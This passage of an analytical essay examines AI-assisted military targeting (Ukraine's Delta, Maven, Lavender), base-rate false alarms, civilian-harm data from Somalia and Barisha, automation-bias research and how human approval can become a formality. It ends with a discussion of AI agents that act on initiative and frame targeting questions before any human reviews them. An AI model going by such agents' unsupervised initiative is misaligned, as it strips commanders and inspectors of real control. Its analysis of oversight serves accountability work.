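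According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, by mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects to the map each month, and the system carried more than 75,000 video streams a day. Units logged 200,218 confirmed hits in June, almost twice the January total. The Mission Control module has replaced two paper forms for reporting drone missions, so a company commander and the General Staff can work from the same records. Units earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to report promptly but also to exaggerate, so the accuracy of the count depends heavily on who confirms the hits.

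*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes how a user can click on a Russian howitzer to see when someone first saw it, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which units they were, so the next unit does not waste shells on a wreck. A battalion chief of staff said that the time from reporting an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. In CEPA's *The Heart of War*, a Ukrainian who had shown Delta to British, Polish and Dutch officers said that such tools had "dramatically reduced friendly fire". These accounts are plausible and come from people close to the fighting, but they are testimony, and the war changed in many other ways over the same period.

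Delta also shows that a force can share software without sharing data. Germany signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to adapt and help develop the system for its own forces, but it will not have access to Ukraine's combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026). German officers could therefore use the system without being able to examine its past errors in combat.

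### One wrong entry, five contributors

A shared map is unreliable if people enter false information. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's statement that Russia manipulates the information in Delta so that Ukraine's partners see advances that have not happened. In Gwara Media's *Syrskyi admits that he sometimes receives false reports from frontline*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, admitted that he also sometimes gets false information from his own side about where units are. He said this causes casualties, because a unit that believes it has a neighbour on its flank may meet the enemy there instead.

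Someone might change the workshop's entry from "tractor repair" to "drone assembly" on the strength of a single intercepted call. If four offices keep separate files, three will still list "tractor repair", and someone may notice the conflict and phone to check. On a shared system, the image analyst, target developer, lawyer and pilots' planners all see "drone assembly" within seconds. The four offices appear to agree, but they are all repeating one entry. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of a similar risk, that people may check less because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

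If the force then bombs a tractor-repair shop, at least five parties contributed to the result. The data owner accepted the change without a second source. The model's developer trained it on pictures in which long crates usually contained drone parts. The system integrator, who connected the model and the databases to the force's working system, set the rule that linked the lorry to the phone call and left the old label off the screen. The analyst treated three matching records as confirmation and wrote the nomination, and the commander approved it. Each can honestly explain one step and point to someone else for the next. Whether any of them is legally liable is a separate question.

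The integrator is the easiest to overlook. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that integrators who do their job well are invisible, and that when something goes wrong people blame developers for "design faults" or users for "user error". Its example is Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. The mathematics behind most codes is sound, but Japanese operators kept reusing the same codeword for Midway, which let the Americans confirm where the attack would come. The paper attributes that failure to how the navy had fitted the tool to its users, whom it should have trained to vary their codewords.

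Their argument is conceptual and concerns decisions to go to war, which they consider much less rehearsed than decisions about the use of force during a war. But in targeting, an integrator's choice can affect thousands of strikes, so the neglect may matter more there. Integrators may also lack the power to object because, as Müller and colleagues note, senior users can overrule them and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities and thorough documentation.

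The integrators of these systems are not hard to identify. Palantir is the prime software integrator for Maven, according to CSIS. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that a small team of Palantir's local specialists in Kyiv adapts the company's software to front-line needs and links the company with government agencies. Delta's developers work for a centre inside Ukraine's defence ministry, so investigators can ask one minister about both the software and its use. With Maven, they may need to see a contract to learn whether Palantir or the Pentagon chose a particular setting.

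### The same feed, different thresholds

Alliances add more contributors. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan) reports that NATO has bought its own version of Maven, partly to share drone and other feeds more easily among its members' forces. But *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Italy acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems.

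A confidence threshold is the score a model's output must reach before the system displays it or lets someone act on it. Suppose the model gives "drone assembly" a score of 70 out of 100. A country with a threshold of 60 will see a target, while an ally with a threshold of 80 will see nothing. If the first country passes the target to the second, the ally's officers may assume that it has met their stricter standard. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same feed, one of which fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for a person to review it. She is mainly concerned about wasted fuel and missed opportunities, but the mismatch would also let each ally say after a bad strike that it had followed its own rules.

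Kreps proposes giving several units identical inputs during exercises and comparing their responses, which would take few resources and reveal differences before a war. She also suggests common score bands, under which a high score could authorise immediate action, a middling score would require human review and a low score would mean collecting more information. Common bands would help allies act together, but they would not make the scores more reliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, and under Kreps's scheme those errors could be acted on without review.

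### Whether more viewers catch more errors

Supporters can reply that a shared picture puts every entry in front of more people, any of whom may notice a mistake. For example, if each user has a 5 per cent chance of spotting that the workshop's label is wrong, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 40 per cent with ten users and over 99 per cent with 100.

This works only if the users' chances are independent, which requires them to know different things or look at different evidence. A hundred people who see the same red symbol marked "drone assembly" are little better than one. The display therefore has to show where the label came from, how old it is and what it replaced. Delta's record of the howitzer suggests that this is practical, although that record covers sightings and attacks rather than doubts. At least one reviewer should also start from the original image or recording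 instead of the map.

Secrecy can leave an ally able to strike a target it has no means of checking. Maven-type systems can filter or redact what they share according to the recipient's clearance, so the ally may receive the target without the intelligence behind it.

Anyone who notices an error also needs someone to report it to. The force has to name an owner for each entry, with the authority to correct it and a duty to answer challenges, and staff must be able to hold the strike until the owner replies. The correction then has to reach every copy, including those outside the system. Maven can export its data as spreadsheets for units not connected to it, and a planner who exported the target list on Monday will still have the wrong entry, "drone assembly", on Tuesday unless someone tells them about the correction.

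## Whether AI makes strikes more precise

People use "precise" in three ways when they describe a strike. They may mean that the weapon lands where the crew aimed it, that the target is what the staff thought it was, or that the strike harms few civilians. If the target list is out of date, a bomb can land within a metre of the listed coordinates and still destroy a tractor-repair shop. An official could rightly call that strike precise while a critic rightly called it a blunder. A force can improve on one of these measures and do no better, or even worse, on the others.

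| Claim | How to measure it | How the strike on the workshop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon lands where aimed | Distance from aim point to impact | The bomb lands on the bakery |
| The target is what the staff thought | Share of struck targets whose function later evidence confirms | The building repairs tractors |
| The strike harms few civilians | Civilians killed and injured, per strike and in total | The bakers are at work |

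### Accurate weapons and wrong targets

A weapon reaches its aim point because of its guidance system and good coordinates. Sending coordinates electronically prevents typing errors but does not correct a wrong aim point. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson described a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that an American team called in with a device whose battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans, who were at the aim point it had been given.

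Identification accuracy is how often a system or analyst correctly identifies an object, place or person. When the identification is wrong, an accurate weapon only makes it more likely that the wrong people die. This happened when a Tomahawk missile hit the school at Minab, which had once stood inside a military compound, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

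Correctly identifying a target may not protect the people inside or next door. In April 2025 US forces bombed the Yemeni port of Ras Isa. The British monitoring group Airwars reports in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that the Pentagon has since accepted killing 80 civilians there. Most of the dead were port staff. In 2017 a strike reportedly aimed at Islamic State snipers brought down a building where civilians were sheltering, and the United States accepted killing 105 of them. A smaller weapon, a different hour or a decision not to strike might have saved lives in these cases, but software that was better at recognising ports or snipers would not have.

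### Why most alarms can be false

AI bears most directly on identification, and the usual way of advertising it is misleading. Suppose a city has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A system finds 90 per cent of the military ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. That sounds good, but it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones:

share of alarms that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15 per cent

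The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because even a small share of the 9,900 civilian vehicles is more than a large share of the other 100. The supplier could truthfully say that the system classifies 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Confusingly, engineers use the word "precision" for the share of flagged vehicles that are correctly flagged, which here is 15 per cent. An error rate therefore means little unless readers know what it is a share of. This includes the rate of roughly 10 per cent reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

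If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same system would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 the Americans retrained Maven's models on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. A model can do well on a column of tanks and still raise mostly false alarms in a town full of delivery vans. Manson's sources similarly said they would accept more errors in a war at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave.

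The staff could raise the confidence threshold. If the system then found only 70 of the military vehicles but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would raise 99 false alarms, and only 41 per cent of its alarms would be right. It would also miss another 20 military vehicles.

Further checks would have to remove 485 of the 495 false alarms, and none of the 90 military vehicles, for nine in ten of the remaining alarms to be right. At 14.4 minutes per alarm, the average for 20 reviewers handling 1,000 targets in a day, checking all 585 alarms would take 140 hours of reviewers' time.

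A second check as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would leave 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77 per cent would be correct. A third such check would raise that to 98 per cent, but the force would then have missed 27 of the 100 military vehicles. These gains depend on the checks being independent, as with many viewers of a shared map, so a useful second check draws on evidence other than the image, such as where a lorry set out from or who has been phoning its driver.

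### Maven's accuracy, then and now

The most widely quoted figures for Maven are the Pentagon's, which Bloomberg published in 2024. According to The Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. These figures, now out of date, show that people did better than the software on that task and that the software performed poorly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. They do not include how often either mistook something else for a tank, so nobody can calculate from them what share of Maven's alarms were right.

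The comparison is also unfair to the software because soldiers score 84 per cent only on the images they look at. CSIS notes that in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones recorded around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the institute that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. If 100 tanks were spread evenly through an area and analysts could view a tenth of the images of it, they would find about eight. Software that looked at every image and recognised 60 per cent of the tanks would find 60, but it would also mislabel an unknown number of other objects as tanks. The most useful test would have been of soldiers working with Maven, since the force meant to use it that way.

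The first generation of models was worse, detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions with an accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, according to passages from Manson's book relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Manson explained to Hendrix why operators disliked them. The software assessed each video frame separately, so the marks on the screen flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The developers also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

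CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven Smart System had improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no figure for identification accuracy. The models have very likely improved, given how far computer vision has come. Results still seem to vary with the task. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon was developing for a possible war with China, and she told Hendrix that sea spray on a lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

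A current test score would help only if the test resembled the place where the force meant to use the system. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that no dataset can cover every aspect of a battlefield, partly because civilians come and go. Developers may therefore optimise a system for technical performance when the law requires something else. For example, even a perfect vehicle detector would not count the people in a nearby bakery.

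### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, Shabibi (2026) tried to measure whether AI had reduced harm to civilians. According to Manson, US forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's summary of the full article gives the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

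| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to a fifth (a little over 30 of 153), may also be due to chance. With numbers this small, a difference of that size would occur roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

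Other things changed in the same period. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. That removed a rule requiring near certainty that a US strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who had headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". US Africa Command disputed his summary but would not describe the standards, citing operational security, according to The Intercept (2019). Shabibi's own article mentions the looser rules, as well as the transfer of approval to lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors.

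The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new, looser ones. Amnesty International found that a strike on 12 November 2017, weeks before Maven's introduction, killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate their fields. A fairer comparison would use only April to November 2017 as the "before" period, so that the looser rules applied both before and after Maven's arrival, but it would include even fewer strikes.

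Later figures also suggest that policy drives the number of strikes. The journalist Dave DeCamp, cited by Common Dreams, counted 48 US strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell under Biden even though Maven spread through the US military during his term. They rose again under Trump, to 106 in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

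It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. Manson told Hendrix that analysts there very quickly stopped using it, and Kraus reports that the operators disconnected it. They started using it again only after a contractor had worked alongside them, and even then more than half of its detections were wrong. So for part of the "after" period, the software was present but switched off. Which strikes it contributed to remains classified.

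The death counts also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces bomb Somalia, so counts with broad inclusion criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rated the local reporting as fair. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 for just four of those years, so they probably include weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since revised its records. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. Outside experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

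The headline of the Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish. The article's narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, holds up better. If early Maven had made strikes in Somalia much safer for civilians, the toll per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed it up. The looser rules may have done so, which means the figures cannot rule out a benefit, but given those figures, the burden of proof is on the people who claim one.

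### The van at Barisha

Counts of this kind can depend heavily on who decides whether the dead were civilians, as one strike in Syria shows. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

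Helicopters hit the van and killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had been working at an olive press and that the cousins were driving him home by the shortest route (Michigan Public, 2023). He said they did not know that Baghdadi was in a house a few hundred yards up the road.

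General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us and it was destroyed". He mentioned it only when a reporter asked about a damaged van in news pictures, according to another NPR report on Michigan Public (2020). The victims' relatives said the cousins ran a van service, and Barakat said there were no weapons on board.

The US military reviewed evidence from NPR and Airwars and concluded in a 14-page assessment that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. NPR sued for the document and obtained a redacted copy. Truthout reported that the copy showed troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the helicopters opened fire, which makes it hard to treat the van's failure to stop as a sign of hostility. The Pentagon said it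 was investigating again, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

Maven apparently detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, which would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterward, when someone with seconds to decide took a van on a village road for a threat. Without the detection, the van might have driven past unnoticed. The public accounts do not establish what the commander saw on the screen or whether anyone told him that the alert came from software.

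The helicopters also hit what they aimed at. On the US account, the strike was therefore precise in all three senses, and it would appear in official statistics as causing no civilian harm. Barakat says it killed two civilians and maimed a third. A study that relied on the military's own classification would count Barisha in Maven's favour.

### How AI could spare civilians

AI targeting could save lives in at least three specific ways, and these are more plausible than the general promise that it will. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people "always say it will save lives" without specifying how.

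Software can detect civilians as well as targets. In Somalia, Maven once detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted, and a model that can find a fighter that way can also find a child. Maven was not used in the 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. He assumed that the people in charge lacked a detection that Maven would have supplied, and that they would have interpreted it correctly. Barisha is a reason to doubt the second assumption, although a clear sighting of a child is harder to misread than a van.

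False alarms make target detection unreliable, but they are much less of a problem for a system that warns staff about civilians. Suppose staff have approved 1,000 targets and have overlooked civilians at 50 of them. A system that catches 90 per cent of those sites, and wrongly warns about 5 per cent of the others, would raise 45 correct warnings and about 48 false ones, so staff would have to recheck only 93 sites. A false warning usually only delays a strike, whereas a false alarm in the search for targets can get somebody killed if nobody catches it.

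AI could also keep the no-strike list up to date. When a school opens or a clinic moves, the change shows up in satellite images, business listings and social media posts. No staff could recheck thousands of entries by hand every week, but software could compare each entry with recent images and refer any that no longer match to an analyst. This may be the most valuable use, because it would catch outdated files before anyone used them to justify a strike.

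Third, AI could help choose the weapon and timing. The Maven Smart System already displays the locations of civilian populations, according to CSIS. It could rank the options for a strike by expected civilian harm as well as by distance, fuel and time. The top option might then be a small bomb dropped on the western end of the workshop after the bakers had gone home. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that it is technically possible to build safeguards for proportionality or estimates of collateral damage into these systems, and write that developers rarely do so. Their doubt seems strongest for proportionality, which requires a judgement about military advantage. Estimating how many people are in a building at a given hour is closer to the forecasting that software already does.

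All three uses also need people to set them up and to act on the warnings, since a warning about a new school does little good if nobody is responsible for responding to it. Airwars reports that the Trump administration has cut funding for critical civilian-protection roles across the Pentagon.

Even if every strike became safer, more civilians might die in total. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If software halved the deaths per strike and the force struck three times as often, deaths would rise by half. Assaad and Dorsey point to reports from Gaza that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Those reports describe this risk, but they don't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the software. Palantir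 replied to Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, which could be true of each strike even if the technology led to more civilian deaths over the whole war.

### A study that could settle the question

A military could test identification accuracy without carrying out strikes. It would collect several hundred old target files for which later evidence showed what the building was and who was inside. Some analysts would get only the files, while others would get the same files and the AI system. Both groups would have as much time as they would get in a war. Civilian buildings, such as tractor-repair shops, would need to make up a realistic majority of the files, or the test would understate false alarms. It would score wrong approvals, missed targets and overlooked civilians separately, because a system can improve one and worsen another.

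Such a test would not show whether fewer civilians die. The force would need to compare real strikes that staff planned with and without AI, in the same theatre, under the same rules and against similar kinds of target. One practical way is to introduce the software to units in random order over a year and use the units still waiting as the comparison. Investigators from outside the chain of command would count the dead without knowing which strikes had involved AI, and report both deaths per strike and total deaths.

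The study would also need about 700 strikes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of telling a risk of 1 in 7 from a risk of 1 in 5. The two groups in Somalia had 64 and 153 strikes. The 13,000 targets of Operation Epic Fury would have been more than enough if some units had worked without the software.

To compare the results of strikes with and without AI, a force would have to record whether and how AI contributed to each one. When Airwars and The Independent asked about particular airstrikes, a spokesperson replied that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in them, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is true, the Pentagon could not make this comparison for its past strikes, and its claims that AI makes strikes more precise are not based on one.

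## How to tell whether human approval is a real decision

The Pentagon may have no way of knowing which strikes involved AI, but officials insist that a human makes the final decision in all of them. Admiral Cooper gave that assurance during Epic Fury. The claim is formally true whenever somebody of the right rank approves the target, whether or not that person had any real chance of deciding otherwise.

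US policy gives inspectors little basis for judging whether human approval is a real decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the congressional armed services committees that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. ARI and its allies wanted the law to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That would help, but an officer with enough time and information is still not making a real decision if they cannot interpret the information or if refusing would end their career.

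Approval is a real decision when the person approving has time to check, can see the underlying evidence, knows enough to question it and is free to refuse. If these conditions hold and some target nominations are wrong, there should be some refusals. An inspector can look for each of the four conditions and for refusals.

### What an inspector would look for

To judge whether reviewers took enough time, the inspector would start with when each reviewer opened and closed each file, rather than the average time per target. If a file contains 90 seconds of video and the reviewer approved it after 20, the reviewer did not watch all of it. If reviewers spent eight seconds on both a radar in the desert and a building in a town, they were not adjusting the check to the risk. A cluster of 40 approvals in the last ten minutes of a shift is another bad sign, as is a long shift. Small Wars Journal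 (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what a system has already detected, tracked and classified. It warns that the click may become "a ritual" in those conditions.

To judge access to evidence, the inspector would ask whether the officer approving the strike on the workshop could open the original image, see its date and find the old "tractor repair" label, and then whether the officer did so. At least one piece of evidence should also be independent of the system that proposed the target. A bill that three members of the House introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the workshop, that source could be an informant in the town or an analyst who watches the loading bay for a morning.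 An intercepted call that seems to confirm the image might not qualify, because a model may have transcribed and translated it. The inspector would therefore have to trace each confirming source back to a sensor or a person.

A competent reviewer must know the subject, such as how a drone workshop differs from a repair shop, and must also know where the software tends to fail. An inspector can test knowledge of the software by asking the reviewer what a score of 70 means, or how snow affects the model's accuracy. Training certificates are weaker evidence. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, so that a new version replaces it before anyone has finished reviewing it. An officer who qualified last year may have learned the weaknesses of a version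 no longer in use, so the inspector should compare the date of the training with the date of the current version.

Written authority to refuse a target nomination is easy to undermine in practice. Approving may take one click while refusing takes a page of explanation, or a refused nomination may go to one reviewer after another until someone accepts it. The inspector should also find out what happens when nobody responds in time, because a system that treats silence as consent can proceed without anyone's approval. The most revealing interviews may be with the last few people who refused, about what their superiors said and where they were posted next.

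### What refusals can and cannot prove

Suppose the log shows 300 nominations and no refusals. If reviewers normally refused one in 100, the chance of a run like that would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The reviewers probably refuse fewer than one in 100 nominations. Whether this is too few depends on how many nominations are wrong. If 100 out of 1,000 are wrong and the reviewers refuse ten, they approve at least 90 wrong ones.

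A healthy refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is catching mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who refuses 100 at random will stop about ten of the mistakes and block about 90 good targets. A reviewer who caught all 100 mistakes would have the same refusal rate, so telling them apart requires checking whether the refused nominations were wrong.

The force can test whether human approval is a real decision by planting old files with known errors among sound ones during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers stop. It should not do so in a live operation, where a missed error could lead to a strike. A fair test would put a handful of bad files into a long run of good ones, because research on automation bias has found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a third of the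 test files are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would after a month of sound recommendations.

### The West Point experiment

Until recently there was hardly any direct evidence on how military people respond to wrong advice from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provided some in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed in 2022.

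Everyone looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten scored ones, with either ten or seven seconds for each. The pictures obscured some of the features, and in the harder rounds could hide one completely.

In each round, participants gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants learned that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and the advice was either right or wrong. These eight combinations and a condition with no advice made nine conditions in total. Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice,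 and as algorithm aversion when someone did not take correct advice from it. They used only the five easier rounds for this, because participants could check those answers themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
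| Counted as algorithm aversion, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), while the public made almost no distinction (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets' distinction is a good sign, because a reviewer who gives more weight to a well-tested system is judging the system and not just obeying it.

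The aversion figures are less reliable. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The analysis counted 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the experiment cannot show how often people rejected good advice, and its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is unreliable. The automation bias result doesn't have this problem. If anything, it understates the cadets' advantage, because only people whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one on the AI's advice, and the cadets were probably right more often.

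Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but they did not test the cause. The public got 52 per cent correct in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but may not capture how confident people felt. Other possible explanations are that ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and that the cadets who volunteered were more careful than those who did not. The main result is also based on only 20 errors by cadets.

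Good judgement was also easier in the experiment than it is in real targeting. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using the Maven Smart System may see an image with the machine's label already on it. No participant was tired, had a commander waiting or had just approved 200 aircraft in a row. Because every error began with a recommendation, the experiment could not measure how often people overlook something because the software failed to flag it. The experiment shows that future officers can resist bad advice in favourable conditions, which supports the case for training, but it does not show that reviewers in Epic Fury resisted bad advice.

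### Trusting a system too little

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. A human made the final decision, and the people on the plane would have lived if the crew had accepted the system's identification.

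Rejecting a system's output is aversion only if the output deserved more trust than the operator gave it. The operators in Somalia who disconnected early versions of Maven may have acted sensibly, because most of the software's detections were wrong. But an officer who has learned from such software to ignore alerts may also ignore a later, better system when it warns that there are children in the building. Training that only teaches officers to be suspicious could therefore make some strikes worse. Officers need to know how often the current version is wrong, at which tasks, and in which direction.

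### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Critics of human approval most often cite Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets, and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

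If a tenth of the people marked were not militants, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours. But what the check covered was a bigger weakness than its speed. Confirming that the target was a man would catch a case where the software had confused a militant with his wife, but not one where it had mistaken a man for a militant, however long the reviewer spent.

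The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

Kahn and colleagues think the first reports were probably wrong about reviewers having only seconds to decide on a strike, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted under the rules of engagement. The military has not published review times or the results of its checks, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

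If the correction is right, it resolves the complaint about time but raises another about where the decision was made. A commander who lowers the confidence threshold from 80 to 60 makes a decision about thousands of people without looking at any of them. Reviewers may then spend ten careful minutes on each name, but the commander's decision has already made their list more error-prone. The inspector would need to see the order that set the threshold, the accompanying error estimate, and the name of whoever signed the order.

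### How a check can become a formality

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in International Law Studies (2025) that the speed, scale and biases that come with AI decision support can turn the legal duty to verify targets and take other precautions into a formality. When this happens, people still carry out each step, so the procedure looks intact, but the steps no longer serve their legal purpose.

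Speed leaves less time for doubts to arise. An analyst who has the workshop's file for two days may remember on the second morning that drone crates don't usually go out on flatbed lorries. Scale forces even a conscientious reviewer to choose which files to examine closely, often by following the software's ranking. Bias then affects how the reviewer interprets those files. Once the screen shows "drone assembly", the reviewer sees long crates and thinks of drones. More time will not help much if the reviewer spends it looking for evidence that confirms the label.

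The law sets no minimum time for approval, so a commander could defend taking one minute to approve a launcher that was about to fire as a target. Taking one minute to approve the workshop would be harder to defend, especially if the haste came from a daily quota the commander had set. Kahn and colleagues object that people tend to blame the software for human error, and they add that a force may instruct staff in its standard procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure is being obedient rather than biased, so an inspector should read the procedures before testing the operators.

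### When software decides what the question is

So far, the human has at least been deciding whether this building is a drone workshop, which is the question that matters. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that newer software, called an AI agent, can settle that question before any human sees it. An AI agent combines a large language model with tools such as databases, searches and sensor controls. It makes a plan, acts, checks the result and repeats these steps until it assesses the goal as met.

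Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armed forces. They take the initiative, for example by sending a drone for another look without asking. They interpret messy and conflicting material. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events unfold. They also remember what worked before. Older software could do little of this, because programmers had to specify in advance what it should look for. A commander can tell an agent in ordinary words that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which.

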